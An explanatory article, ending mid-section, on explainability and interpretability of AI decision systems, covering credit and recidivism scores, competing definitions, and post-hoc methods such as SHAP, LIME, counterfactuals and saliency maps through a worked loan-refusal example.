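# Explainability and interpretability in deployed AI systems, and whether explainability should have come first

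## What makes an AI system a black box?

An AI system is a black box, or opaque model, when people cannot follow how it turns its input into its output. Banks, courts and hospitals use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, who gets bail and who needs treatment. Researchers who want to make these systems easier to understand pursue two goals, explainability and interpretability. Explainability is how far anyone can account for a system's decision in terms that the person asking can understand and use. Interpretability is how far a person can inspect the model itself and follow how it computes its output. Many writers use the words interchangeably, but a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

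### How a trained model works

A model, in this sense, is a formula that turns input variables into an output. The input variables are the pieces of information someone gives it, such as an applicant's income, debts and missed payments. The output is a number or a label, for instance the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Between the two stand the parameters, numbers that fix how much each input counts. In the simplest case the formula multiplies each input by its own parameter and adds up the results:

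score = b₁ × (input 1) + b₂ × (input 2) + …

People used to choose the parameters themselves. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) traces the practice back to at least 1928, when a scoring system for predicting parole violations added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Physicians still build medical scores by hand, which is slow. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables to try to build one.

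Training automates that search. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes, picks a general form for the formula, and runs a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the outcomes as closely as possible. A patient expert could probably still write passable rules for loans, but nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a face or continuing a sentence. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that the company designs the rules for training its language models, but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

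Training does not by itself make a model unreadable. Rudin prints, in full, a trained model that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found these three rules by searching for the list that minimises

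(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The search took less than a minute on the Florida data, and the result looks like something a court clerk might have jotted down.

A neural network, the type of model behind today's language models, also consists largely of multiplications and additions. It arranges them in layers, and the results of each layer go through a simple non-linear step before becoming the inputs of the next. The largest networks have many billions of parameters, called weights. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a person who read one weight per second would need more than thirty years to get through a billion of them, and would understand little at the end because a single weight rarely means anything apart from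 the others. Rudin cites the old psychological finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, which is enough for a set of three rules.

### Complexity and secrecy

An AI system can be a black box either because it is too complex for people to understand or because a company keeps its formula secret, however simple that formula is. Rudin uses the term for both cases and notes that some models are both complex and secret.

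COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is the best-known case of secrecy. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces the formula for the risk of violent reoffending from the COMPAS documentation. The formula adds up five weighted terms: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, vocational and educational problems, and history of noncompliance. However, the documentation prints only the letter w in place of each weight. COMPAS as a whole uses 137 questionnaire variables, and the documentation lists which answers feed into each term but not how. Rudin judges that COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if the company published the missing numbers.

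Outsiders cannot even check whether the published COMPAS formula is the real one. According to the documentation, the score falls with age in a straight line. Rudin and colleagues tested this by plotting scores against age for defendants in Broward County and looking at the lowest score at each age. Those scores should belong to people with no earlier record, for whom the other terms add nothing, so they should reflect the effect of age alone. Instead of following a straight line, the decline slowed with age. The general reoffending score dropped by roughly 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, by 0.032 a year from there to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The reconstruction rests on assumptions about answers the researchers could not see, and only the company could confirm it. Secrecy also hides data-entry errors. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, Rudin calculates, more than half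 of all COMPAS questionnaires contain at least one error, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation has little chance of catching it.

With a large neural network the situation is reversed. OpenAI's engineers can look up every weight in the models they train, but they still describe the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". A company that publishes all its weights puts outsiders in the same position. This still helps, because, as Rudin points out, anyone studying an open but complicated model at least knows its form and which variables it uses, and can analyse it piece by piece. With a secret model they may not even be able to submit test cases. Secrecy can also lead to more complicated models, since a very short formula is easy to reconstruct from its outputs and an owner who wants to protect it has a reason to make it longer.

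Publishing how a system works ends its secrecy but doesn't make it less complex. Credit scoring in Germany is a recent example of publication. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau must disclose what data it holds and takes into account, but not how its formula weighs them, because the legislature had meant to protect trade secrets, the law firm Hunton reported. On 17 March 2026, after two rulings of the EU's highest court had made its old practice hard to defend, the country's dominant bureau, SCHUFA, which holds data on more than 68 million people, replaced a score built from about 250 data attributes with one built from twelve published criteria. A person with no recorded payment failure gets 264 points, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Someone who has just settled one gets 100, rising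 to 135 after a year and 152 after two. The points from the twelve criteria add up to a total between 100 and 999, and SCHUFA promises that people can work out their own score without statistical expertise.

This disclosure is about as complete as anyone could ask, but its reach is still limited. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* puts take-up at around a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), also collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped although nothing in their finances had changed. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. A handful of complaints cannot show how common this feeling is, and by SCHUFA's own count only 8 per cent of consumers fell into a lower class. But the complaint makes sense, because a table of points shows how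 the bureau arrived at a number, not why twelve criteria should now rate the same person lower than 250 attributes did.

### One refused loan, four people asking about it

An invented case helps to separate the different demands. A lender uses a trained model to estimate each applicant's risk of default, or failure to repay. The average applicant's risk is 0.30, and the lender refuses anyone at 0.50 or above. It turns down one applicant whose risk is 0.80. Her risk is 0.50 above the average and would have to fall by more than 0.30 for the lender to accept her. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. The developer who built the model may work for another company.

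The applicant wants to know the main reasons the lender refused her and what she could do to reverse the decision. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM's research division, describes her needs in similar terms. A single sentence could be enough. Rudin gives the example of telling a refused applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. This is a counterfactual explanation, and she can use it without seeing the formula.

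The loan officer has to decide whether to trust the 0.80. She may know something that is not in the database, such as that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, and if the model is opaque she cannot tell how much that should change the estimate. Comparing the applicant with earlier customers may help her more than a list of reasons. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a web demonstration of IBM's explanation software, built around a loan model, that shows the loan officer earlier customers with similar profiles and whether they repaid. It gives the bank customer and the data scientist different explanations of the same model.

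The developer needs to know whether the model is broken. A model can get good results on past data for bad reasons. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the image, which identifies the type of machine and is unrelated to the patient's lungs. A loan model could similarly rely on a quirk in how one branch fills in its forms. To find such a fault, the developer needs to look at many cases, including those where the model's predictions are least certain. The developer can also understand technical output that would baffle the applicant.

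The regulator asks whether the lender is acting lawfully. One refusal seldom settles that, because any unlawful pattern lies in how the model treats whole groups of applicants. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in *Managing explanations* (2025) that deep learning and large language models are often difficult to explain, which creates problems for both financial institutions and their regulators.

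Calling a system "explainable" therefore means little without specifying to whom. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), using credit scoring as its example, argues that current explanation tools serve developers and that their output is alien to people without experience in machine learning. On this view, a lender could use the best available tools and satisfy its engineers, yet leave a refused applicant no better informed.

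The four questions also differ in scope. The applicant and the loan officer are asking about one decision, and researchers call an answer to that a local explanation. The regulator and, for the most part, the developer need a global explanation, which covers the behaviour of the whole model. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the other. Rudin describes a loan model that refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as "at least 4 bad past trades", or a recent late payment combined with a high share of late accounts. The list might have hundreds of conditions, too many for anyone to take in, but the refused applicant needs to see only one that she met, which is a complete and correct reason for her refusal. Conversely, a regulator may learn that debt raises the estimated risk for applicants in general without learning whether debt contributed much to her 0.80.

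### Where the explanation comes from

Rudin's list of conditions needs no separate explanation, because the reason the applicant reads is part of the calculation. A model that people can follow directly like this is inherently interpretable. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, where the developer first builds an opaque model and a separate method then accounts for its outputs. One common method fits a simpler model to the opaque model's outputs and presents it as a guide to the opaque model. Arya and colleagues work through a bank scenario in which post-hoc methods are the natural choice, since they assume that the bank already has a complex approval process and wants to preserve as much of it as possible. That assumption is realistic, and it matters because once an opaque system is in place and working, any explanation has to be added to it.

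An added explanation can be convincing even when it is wrong about the model it describes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) sets out two standards that researchers use to judge explanations. An explanation is faithful if it matches the reasoning the model actually used, and plausible if it convinces people. The paper gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by humans. Its output can be plausible without being faithful, because the generator learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing in its training requires the text to match the computation it is supposed to describe.

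Suppose the lender adds a generator of this kind to its model. The 0.80 came mostly from a burst of recent credit enquiries, but the letter to the applicant gives her debt as the reason, because loan officers in the past usually wrote about debt. The explanation seems reasonable to her, so she spends a year paying the debt down and applies again, and the lender refuses her again. An explanation can also be faithful but useless to her, as a printout of every weight in the model would be, even with the calculation for her case worked through line by line.

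A convincing but unfaithful explanation is the more dangerous of the two failures when someone with power acts on it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the hypothetical example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. For that judge, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. It is also hard to detect. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but they cannot observe a language model's reasoning directly, so they judge faithfulness by indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary by task or model.

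Critics argue that developers and institutions adopted opaque AI systems when they should have required explanations first. Whether they are right depends partly on which should have come first, an explanation that a rejected applicant can use or a model whose workings people can understand.

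## How do explainability and interpretability differ?

Explainability is whether people can understand and use the reasons for a decision, and interpretability is whether they can follow the model that produced it. These are working definitions, as prominent researchers and standards bodies use the words differently. The US government's standards institute comes close to swapping them.

The disagreement over definitions can cause practical trouble. Suppose a bank's contract with a developer calls for an "interpretable" credit model. The developer might deliver a short list of rules, a neural network plus a tool that writes each refused applicant a letter giving reasons, or a neural network whose inner workings researchers have partly mapped. Each would meet at least one published definition of the term.

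### Rival definitions

Many authors make no distinction. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes a much-cited 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system's output in understandable terms to a human. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) uses nearly the same wording. If interpretability is the ability to explain, the two words mean the same thing, and a clear letter explaining an unreadable model would be enough to make that model interpretable.

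In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several different ideas. Some concern transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works. The rest fall under what Lipton calls post-hoc interpretability, which is any useful information extracted from a finished model, such as a sentence of reasons or a set of similar cases, even if it doesn't show how the model works. Transparency is close to interpretability in the working sense, while post-hoc interpretability overlaps with explainability.

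Lipton also divides transparency into three levels:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it always arrives at a single solution.

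A model can do well on one level and badly on another. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints. A clerk could trace one applicant's path through it in a minute or two, but nobody could take in the whole tree. Even a weight with a plain meaning can be fragile. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. An unwieldy list of rules may also be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For such reasons, Lipton does not call any family of models inherently interpretable.

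Rudin distinguishes interpretability from explainability by the developer's approach. In her definitions, as quoted by Broniatowski, an interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or keeps it consistent with what people know about the subject. For example, a credit model might be restricted so that the estimated risk never falls as missed payments rise. An explainable model is an opaque one for which someone has built a second model to explain the first. Rudin considers even the word "explanation" misleading here, and she distrusts the practice because the second model can be wrong about the first. Her argument that developers should have put interpretability first is therefore a call for restricted models rather than more explanations.

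Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a trained neural network, so they apply the word "interpretability" to the kind of model that Rudin wants to replace. They don't restrict the model's form, and they start work after training. Their field is hard to classify because its findings come after the fact, like a letter of reasons, but are about the mechanism. Lipton concedes that the line between transparency and post-hoc methods is not absolute, because some post-hoc analysis tries to discover what individual parameters do. In the working sense, these researchers are trying to make a network more interpretable by making it easier for a human to follow.

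The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the words differently again. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the output in the context of the system's purpose. Under these definitions, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, while interpretability concerns why it did and what the decision means to the user. A printout of the lender's formula would serve explainability, and a letter giving the applicant the reasons for the decision would serve interpretability. A draft taxonomy from NIST (2021) made much the same distinction. NIST is now revising the framework.

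In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on the subject, TS 6254. ISO (2025) acknowledges there that the field's terminology is inconsistent. Because companies have to comply with rules that may use either word, the specification uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for whatever enables a given audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. The draft that ISO (2025) circulated in March of that year keeps a narrower term, "intrinsic interpretability", for a model that holds its decision process in an intelligible form, and notes that millions of parameters do not usually count as intelligible. It also defines "black box" in two ways, as a "closed box", from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs, and as an "opaque box", which lacks intrinsic interpretability.

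| Who | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Part of interpretability | Ability to explain or present output in terms a human understands |
| Lipton | Part of interpretability (post-hoc) | Several ideas, including transparency and post-hoc information |
| Rudin | A second model accounts for an opaque one | The model itself has a form that people can use or that respects knowledge of the subject |
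| Mechanistic interpretability researchers | – | Working out the computations inside a trained network |
| NIST | How the system works | What the output means, given the system's purpose |
| ISO | Umbrella term: an audience can comprehend the reasons for behaviour | In the draft, a model whose decision process is intelligible in itself |

### The psychological case for two requirements

NIST's usage is based on an argument from psychology instead of computer science, though it looks perverse next to Rudin's. Broniatowski, whose report NIST published as IR 8367, draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a theory of memory and decision-making. According to this theory, people form several mental representations of a piece of information at once. Some are verbatim, such as the exact figure. Others are gists, which keep only the meaning, such as "essentially no chance of rain". People prefer to decide using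 the least precise representation that still makes a meaningful distinction.

Broniatowski distinguishes explanation from interpretation by level of detail. An explanation describes in detail the process that produced an output, so it is close to verbatim. An interpretation gives the gist, drawing on the knowledge and values of the person interpreting the output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software has detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

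Suppose a system advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics for a sore throat. To explain the advice, the system would list the weight on each symptom and show the arithmetic that gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance that the illness is bacterial. To interpret it, the system would tell the doctor that antibiotics would almost certainly not help and could have unpleasant side effects, and that needless use breeds resistance, which harms other people. The arithmetic might help an engineer find a bug, but the doctor needs to know the consequences of prescribing.

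More detail does not amount to insight. Broniatowski imagines several programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless. One is right 26.7 per cent of the time and another 52.4 per cent. A novice who simply compares these figures will reject the program with the lower score. A computer scientist will see that it is the better of the two, because reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3 per cent of the time, whereas the other is little better than guessing at random.

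If people do form these representations separately, a developer who supplies one has not supplied the other, so a specification should list them as two requirements. Broniatowski adds that people differ in how much detail they want and can use, so the right mix depends on the audience. Decades of experiments, many about how people handle numbers, support the general psychology, but the report cites only preliminary data for the specific split between interpreting and explaining.

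The argument also supports the two requirements more than it supports NIST's choice of labels, since the psychology would be the same if NIST swapped the labels. In Broniatowski's example of a rejected rental application, an assessor who sees the applicant as a risk because they have no rental history is interpreting the algorithm's recommendation, while a landlord who tells the applicant "you don't have a rental history" is giving a causal explanation. Both convey the same information, and most people would call either one an explanation.

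### What practitioners mean by the words

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked 15 people in companies and universities who work on language-processing systems to define both terms. Seven agreed that the words are interchangeable. Yet ten of the 15 described explainability as accounting for a model's output, in one participant's words "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", and ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself, regardless of any particular output. Only eight people had insisted on a distinction, so at least two of the ten who gave each description had also called the words interchangeable. Some people seem to recognise two different things without thinking that each needs its own word.

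These majority definitions agree with the working definitions and conflict with NIST's. The evidence is thin, since the researchers got only 15 interviews from the 94 experts they approached and covered only one branch of AI. They also found that company practitioners used the terms more consistently than academics did. One participant's example of interpretability was knowing how a model's weights are updated, which is a fact about training and belongs to what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency.

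Researchers disagree about both how the two properties are related and what to call them. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, identifies three positions. Some authors hold that interpretability comes first, and that a model with transparent workings is explainable by default. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that not every interpretable model yields a valid explanation. A third group uses the words interchangeably. Zhong chose the literature to illustrate the range of views, so the paper cannot show how common each position is.

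Zhong proposes treating the words as names for two acts. A person interprets when making sense of something and explains when conveying an account to someone else. An engineer interprets the model and writes an explanation to the applicant, who then has to interpret it. This distinction is useful because it shows how a good explanation can still fail, since the recipient may read it differently from the way the sender meant it.

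### One property without the other

There would be little point in separating explainability from interpretability if either guaranteed the other, as some researchers in Zhong's survey believe. We can test whether either does with the case of the refused loan applicant, whose estimated risk of default was 0.80 when the lender's limit was 0.50.

Suppose the lender uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models this way and gives interpretability as a reason. Like simpler scoring formulas, it adds up weighted inputs, and it then converts the total, t, into a probability:

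risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The applicant's total is 1.39, which gives a risk of 0.80. The lender refuses her because this is above its limit of 0.50, which corresponds to a total of zero. The model is interpretable because the lender publishes every weight and any statistician can follow the calculation. But the lender hasn't explained the decision to the applicant, who has a page of coefficients and no idea what to do about her refusal. The EU's highest court has likewise ruled that handing over an algorithm is not an explanation.

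Somebody could work out an explanation from that page. If each $1,000 of debt adds 0.5 to the total, then owing $2,800 less would have taken her just below zero, and the lender would have accepted her. But somebody has to do the sum, decide that debt is more worth mentioning than her age or her postcode, and put the result into a sentence. An interpretable model therefore supplies reliable material for an explanation, but turning that material into an explanation takes almost no work with three short rules and quite a lot with 40 coefficients.

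Now suppose the lender uses a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands. Its staff can still rerun the applicant's details through it, lowering her debt a little each time, until they find that $3,000 less would have brought her risk to 0.48. They know this is true of the model because they tested it, and they can tell the applicant, who can act on it. But they still don't know how the network uses debt to calculate risk. Similarly, Lipton notes that we accept people's reasons for their decisions although nobody can inspect the workings of their brains.

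This case counts against the view that explainable models are interpretable by default. That view can be true only if "interpretable" means that the recipient can understand the explanation she receives, and then it is no longer about the model's internal workings.

An explanation of an unreadable model may misstate why the model made its decision. The ISO draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which gives enough information to choose that decision, whether or not the system relied on it. The sentence about $3,000 avoids this risk because it reports only what the network would do with a different input. If the lender had written that debt was the main reason for the refusal, that would have been a rationale, and rerunning the model with less debt is not enough to establish one.

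Sheh and Monteath (2026) write in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that an infinite number of explanations can fit any one decision, but only one is faithful to the process that produced it. They think this faithfulness matters more in some settings than in others. When a household robot surprises its owner, they would accept an explanation that is easy to follow over one that is strictly true. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they want explanations that come from the decision process itself.

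### Do we need these concepts?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks have always been explainable. They consider four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. In the oldest, explaining an event means deducing it from a general law and particular facts. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet near. Adding the friction of the table, the starting distance and the detailed laws of magnetic force would make the explanation harder to understand, but the ball's movement could still be deduced from it. They conclude that complexity can make an explanation worse but doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

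Erasmus and colleagues apply this to an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. In clinical use, it agreed with expert radiologists in 90 per cent of cases. An explanation of one of its classifications would list the numbers that encode the image, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that the system picks the most probable category. The classification follows from that list. The other three accounts, which explain events by statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms, also fit the network. They argue that complexity destroys understanding rather than explanation, and that understanding depends on who is trying to understand. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, for example by covering a single patient instead of all of them, or by approximating the network with a simpler model.

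Sheh and Monteath find the same sort of printout "neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful". The two verdicts are compatible because they rest on different standards for an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers want an explanation to suit its audience, but they reply that nobody can understand a thing without having an explanation of it, so having the explanation must be separate from understanding it. That seems right for science, where a difficult explanation can be published before anyone understands it, but it is less help to a person who has just been refused a loan. Explainability in the working sense takes account of the person asking, so a list of weights does not provide it.

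Their argument still shows why it is wrong to say that a network's outputs have no explanation when its developer has published the weights. No fact about the calculation is missing, but people cannot take the explanation in. Outsiders lack the facts themselves only when the model is secret, as COMPAS is.

The philosopher Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2019), doubts that the concept is worth defining. According to Erasmus and colleagues, Krishnan argues that searching for a definition encourages people to think that more transparency is the only solution to problems caused by opacity, when there are others. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a paper whose author takes the same position, denying that there is a black box problem and arguing that tracing the causal path to an algorithm's conclusion does not help anyone understand that conclusion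 rationally. On this view, interpretability is a means to other ends, which people should pursue directly.

This is persuasive for some purposes. Without looking inside the model, a lender can check whether it treats women worse than men by comparing refusals and later defaults for both groups, and a hospital can test whether a diagnostic system works by running a trial. Lipton says something similar about trust. If trusting a model means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy, and interpretability adds nothing. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes the more moderate position that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it threatens efforts to make sure that a model works beyond the data it learned from and to help clinicians and machines decide well together.

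Tests, however, only measure what someone has thought to check. The chest x-ray network that relied on the word "portable" could score well on images from the same source as its training data. Lipton observes that people tend to ask for interpretability when the score a model was built to maximise leaves out something they care about. A hiring algorithm should find productive workers and also be ethical and legal, but only productivity is easy to measure. Decisions that a person and a model make together are also hard to protect by testing the model alone. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that when physicians cannot understand a model's reasoning, a computer-aided decision becomes an automated one. Erasmus and colleagues reply more simply that having other remedies is no reason to leave interpretability undefined.

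Krishnan's argument is weakest where someone is owed the explanation itself. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), a philosophical essay sceptical of complete transparency, still holds that a liberal society could not accept a failure to even try to explain systems that discriminate against people already exposed to injustice. American credit law imposes a specific duty of this kind. The regulation Broniatowski quotes requires a lender that refuses an applicant to disclose the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An audit showing that the model is accurate and fair does not meet this requirement, because the lender must still give the reasons on which the model relied.

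## Are explanations added to an opaque model true to it?

An American lender that refuses an applicant has to disclose the factors its model actually used. The lender can copy these from a short list of rules, but it needs a separate method to work them out afterwards if the model is opaque. Three kinds of method are common. LIME and SHAP produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input variable contributed to one output. Counterfactual explanations state what change would have reversed the decision. Saliency maps shade the parts of an image that affected the output. Language models can also write reasons for their own answers, which need separate tests. All of these are tools for explainability, since they account for an output without making the model easier to follow, but their explanations may not be faithful to what the model computed.

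A small version of the loan case gives us a standard for checking these explanations. Suppose the refused applicant has two problems on her file, a large debt and a record of missed payments. The lender runs her details through an opaque model four times: with both problems, with only the debt, with only the missed payments, and with neither.

| Debt | Missed payments | Predicted risk | Decision |
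|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.30 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 0.45 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 0.55 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 | Refuse |

The debt alone adds 0.15 to the risk and the missed payments alone add 0.25, but together they add 0.50, which is 0.10 more than the sum of the two. Any method that gives each factor a single number has to assign that extra 0.10 to one of them or split it between them.

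### SHAP and LIME

SHAP splits the extra equally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players according to what each one brings. What the debt brings depends on what is already on the file: 0.15 if the debt comes first, and 0.25 if it comes after the missed payments. The Shapley value averages over every possible order. For input i, the formula is

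φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. f(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is what i adds to that subset. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each ordering counts for half:

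debt = ½ × (0.45 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.20

missed payments = ½ × (0.55 − 0.30) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.45) = 0.30

The scores and the starting risk of 0.30 add up to exactly 0.80. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that explain an output by adding up one score per input, only Shapley values combine it with two other properties. The first is that an absent input gets a score of zero. The second is that an input's score never falls when a change to the model increases that input's contribution or leaves it the same.

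In practice, SHAP has to approximate. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other people in the data and averages the results. The simplest version picks those values without regard to the ones it keeps. It might therefore pair the applicant's mortgage with someone else's very low income, and the model's output for that very unlikely borrower would count towards her explanation. The number of subsets also doubles with each added input, passing a million at twenty inputs, so the software usually works from a sample of them.

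LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a year earlier, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off parts of it at random, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
2. Run every copy through the opaque model and record the output.
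3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks the more it differs from the original.
4. Fit a linear formula with a limited number of terms, such as ten, to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the opaque model's output for copy z, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

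The loan case has only four possible copies. If all four count equally, LIME's coefficients are 0.20 for the debt and 0.30 for the missed payments, the same as SHAP's, although the fitted formula puts the applicant's risk at 0.775 instead of 0.80. If the copy with both problems removed gets almost no weight, because it is the least like her, the coefficients become 0.25 and 0.35. All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Her risk would fall by 0.25 if she cleared her debt today, and 0.20 is the average of that fall and the fall if she had no missed payments. But somebody has to choose the weighting, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's was chosen by rule of thumb. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds that randomly sampling the copies adds further uncertainty.

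Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models for which they knew which words mattered. They trained models to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, limited each model to ten words per review, and checked how many of those words LIME found. On average it found more than 90 per cent. This is good evidence that LIME can identify which inputs a model uses, but the models were simple enough to understand without it, and the test did not check whether LIME got the direction or size of each word's effect right.

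LIME also exposed a real fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist. The classifier was right 94 per cent of the time on test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were atheist. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy on ordinary web pages about religion rose from 57.3 to 69.0 per cent. An attribution can therefore be a useful lead for a developer, who can go on to check it. But LIME cannot explain some kinds of behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches one by one will not reveal why, because the tint covers the whole picture.

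### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out to give people something they could act on without having to understand the model. Their method searches for the smallest change to a person's details that produces the desired output. It looks for new details x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

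where x stands for the person's actual details, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures how far the new details are from the old ones. The software raises λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. For d, they suggest dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This favours answers that change only one or two things.

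In the loan case, clearing the debt leaves the applicant's risk at 0.55, which is still a refusal. Clearing the missed payments brings it down to 0.45, and the lender approves her. She could not have worked this out from the SHAP attributions, because subtracting the 0.30 for missed payments from her 0.80 gives 0.50, which is a refusal. SHAP divides up the whole gap between her risk and that of an applicant with neither problem, whereas the counterfactual shows what happens when one thing changes and the rest of her file stays the same.

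Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model once more. That makes it easier to trust than an attribution, but it describes only one of many alternatives, and which one depends on the choice of distance measure, d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a below-average prediction, a crude distance measure gave a counterfactual in which the previous grade average was 8.4 instead of 2.7. A measure that allowed for the variables' different scales raised the average only to 2.9 and the exam score from 18.3 to 34.1. Both counterfactuals were true of the network, although no student could have a grade average of 8.4.

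For black students, the counterfactuals changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, so a letter about missed payments does not prove that the lender did not discriminate. The letter may not help the applicant either, if the missed payments stay on her record for years whatever she does. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for this reason.

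### Saliency maps

With images, the inputs are pixels, and a list of scores for thousands of them would mean nothing to anyone. A saliency map turns the scores into a picture. The basic version computes the gradient,

E = ∂S/∂x

where S is the network's score for a label such as "bird" and x stands for the pixel values. The software works backwards through the network to find how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and draws the pixels with the largest effects most brightly. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies them by the difference between the two. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, and GradCAM draws a coarser map from the network's last image-processing layer.

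Even an accurate saliency map leaves out most of what a person would want to know, because it shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Researchers often judged the maps by eye, and a map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They took a trained image classifier, replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the output end, and redrew the maps at each stage. In a separate test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks scored above 95 per cent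 on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

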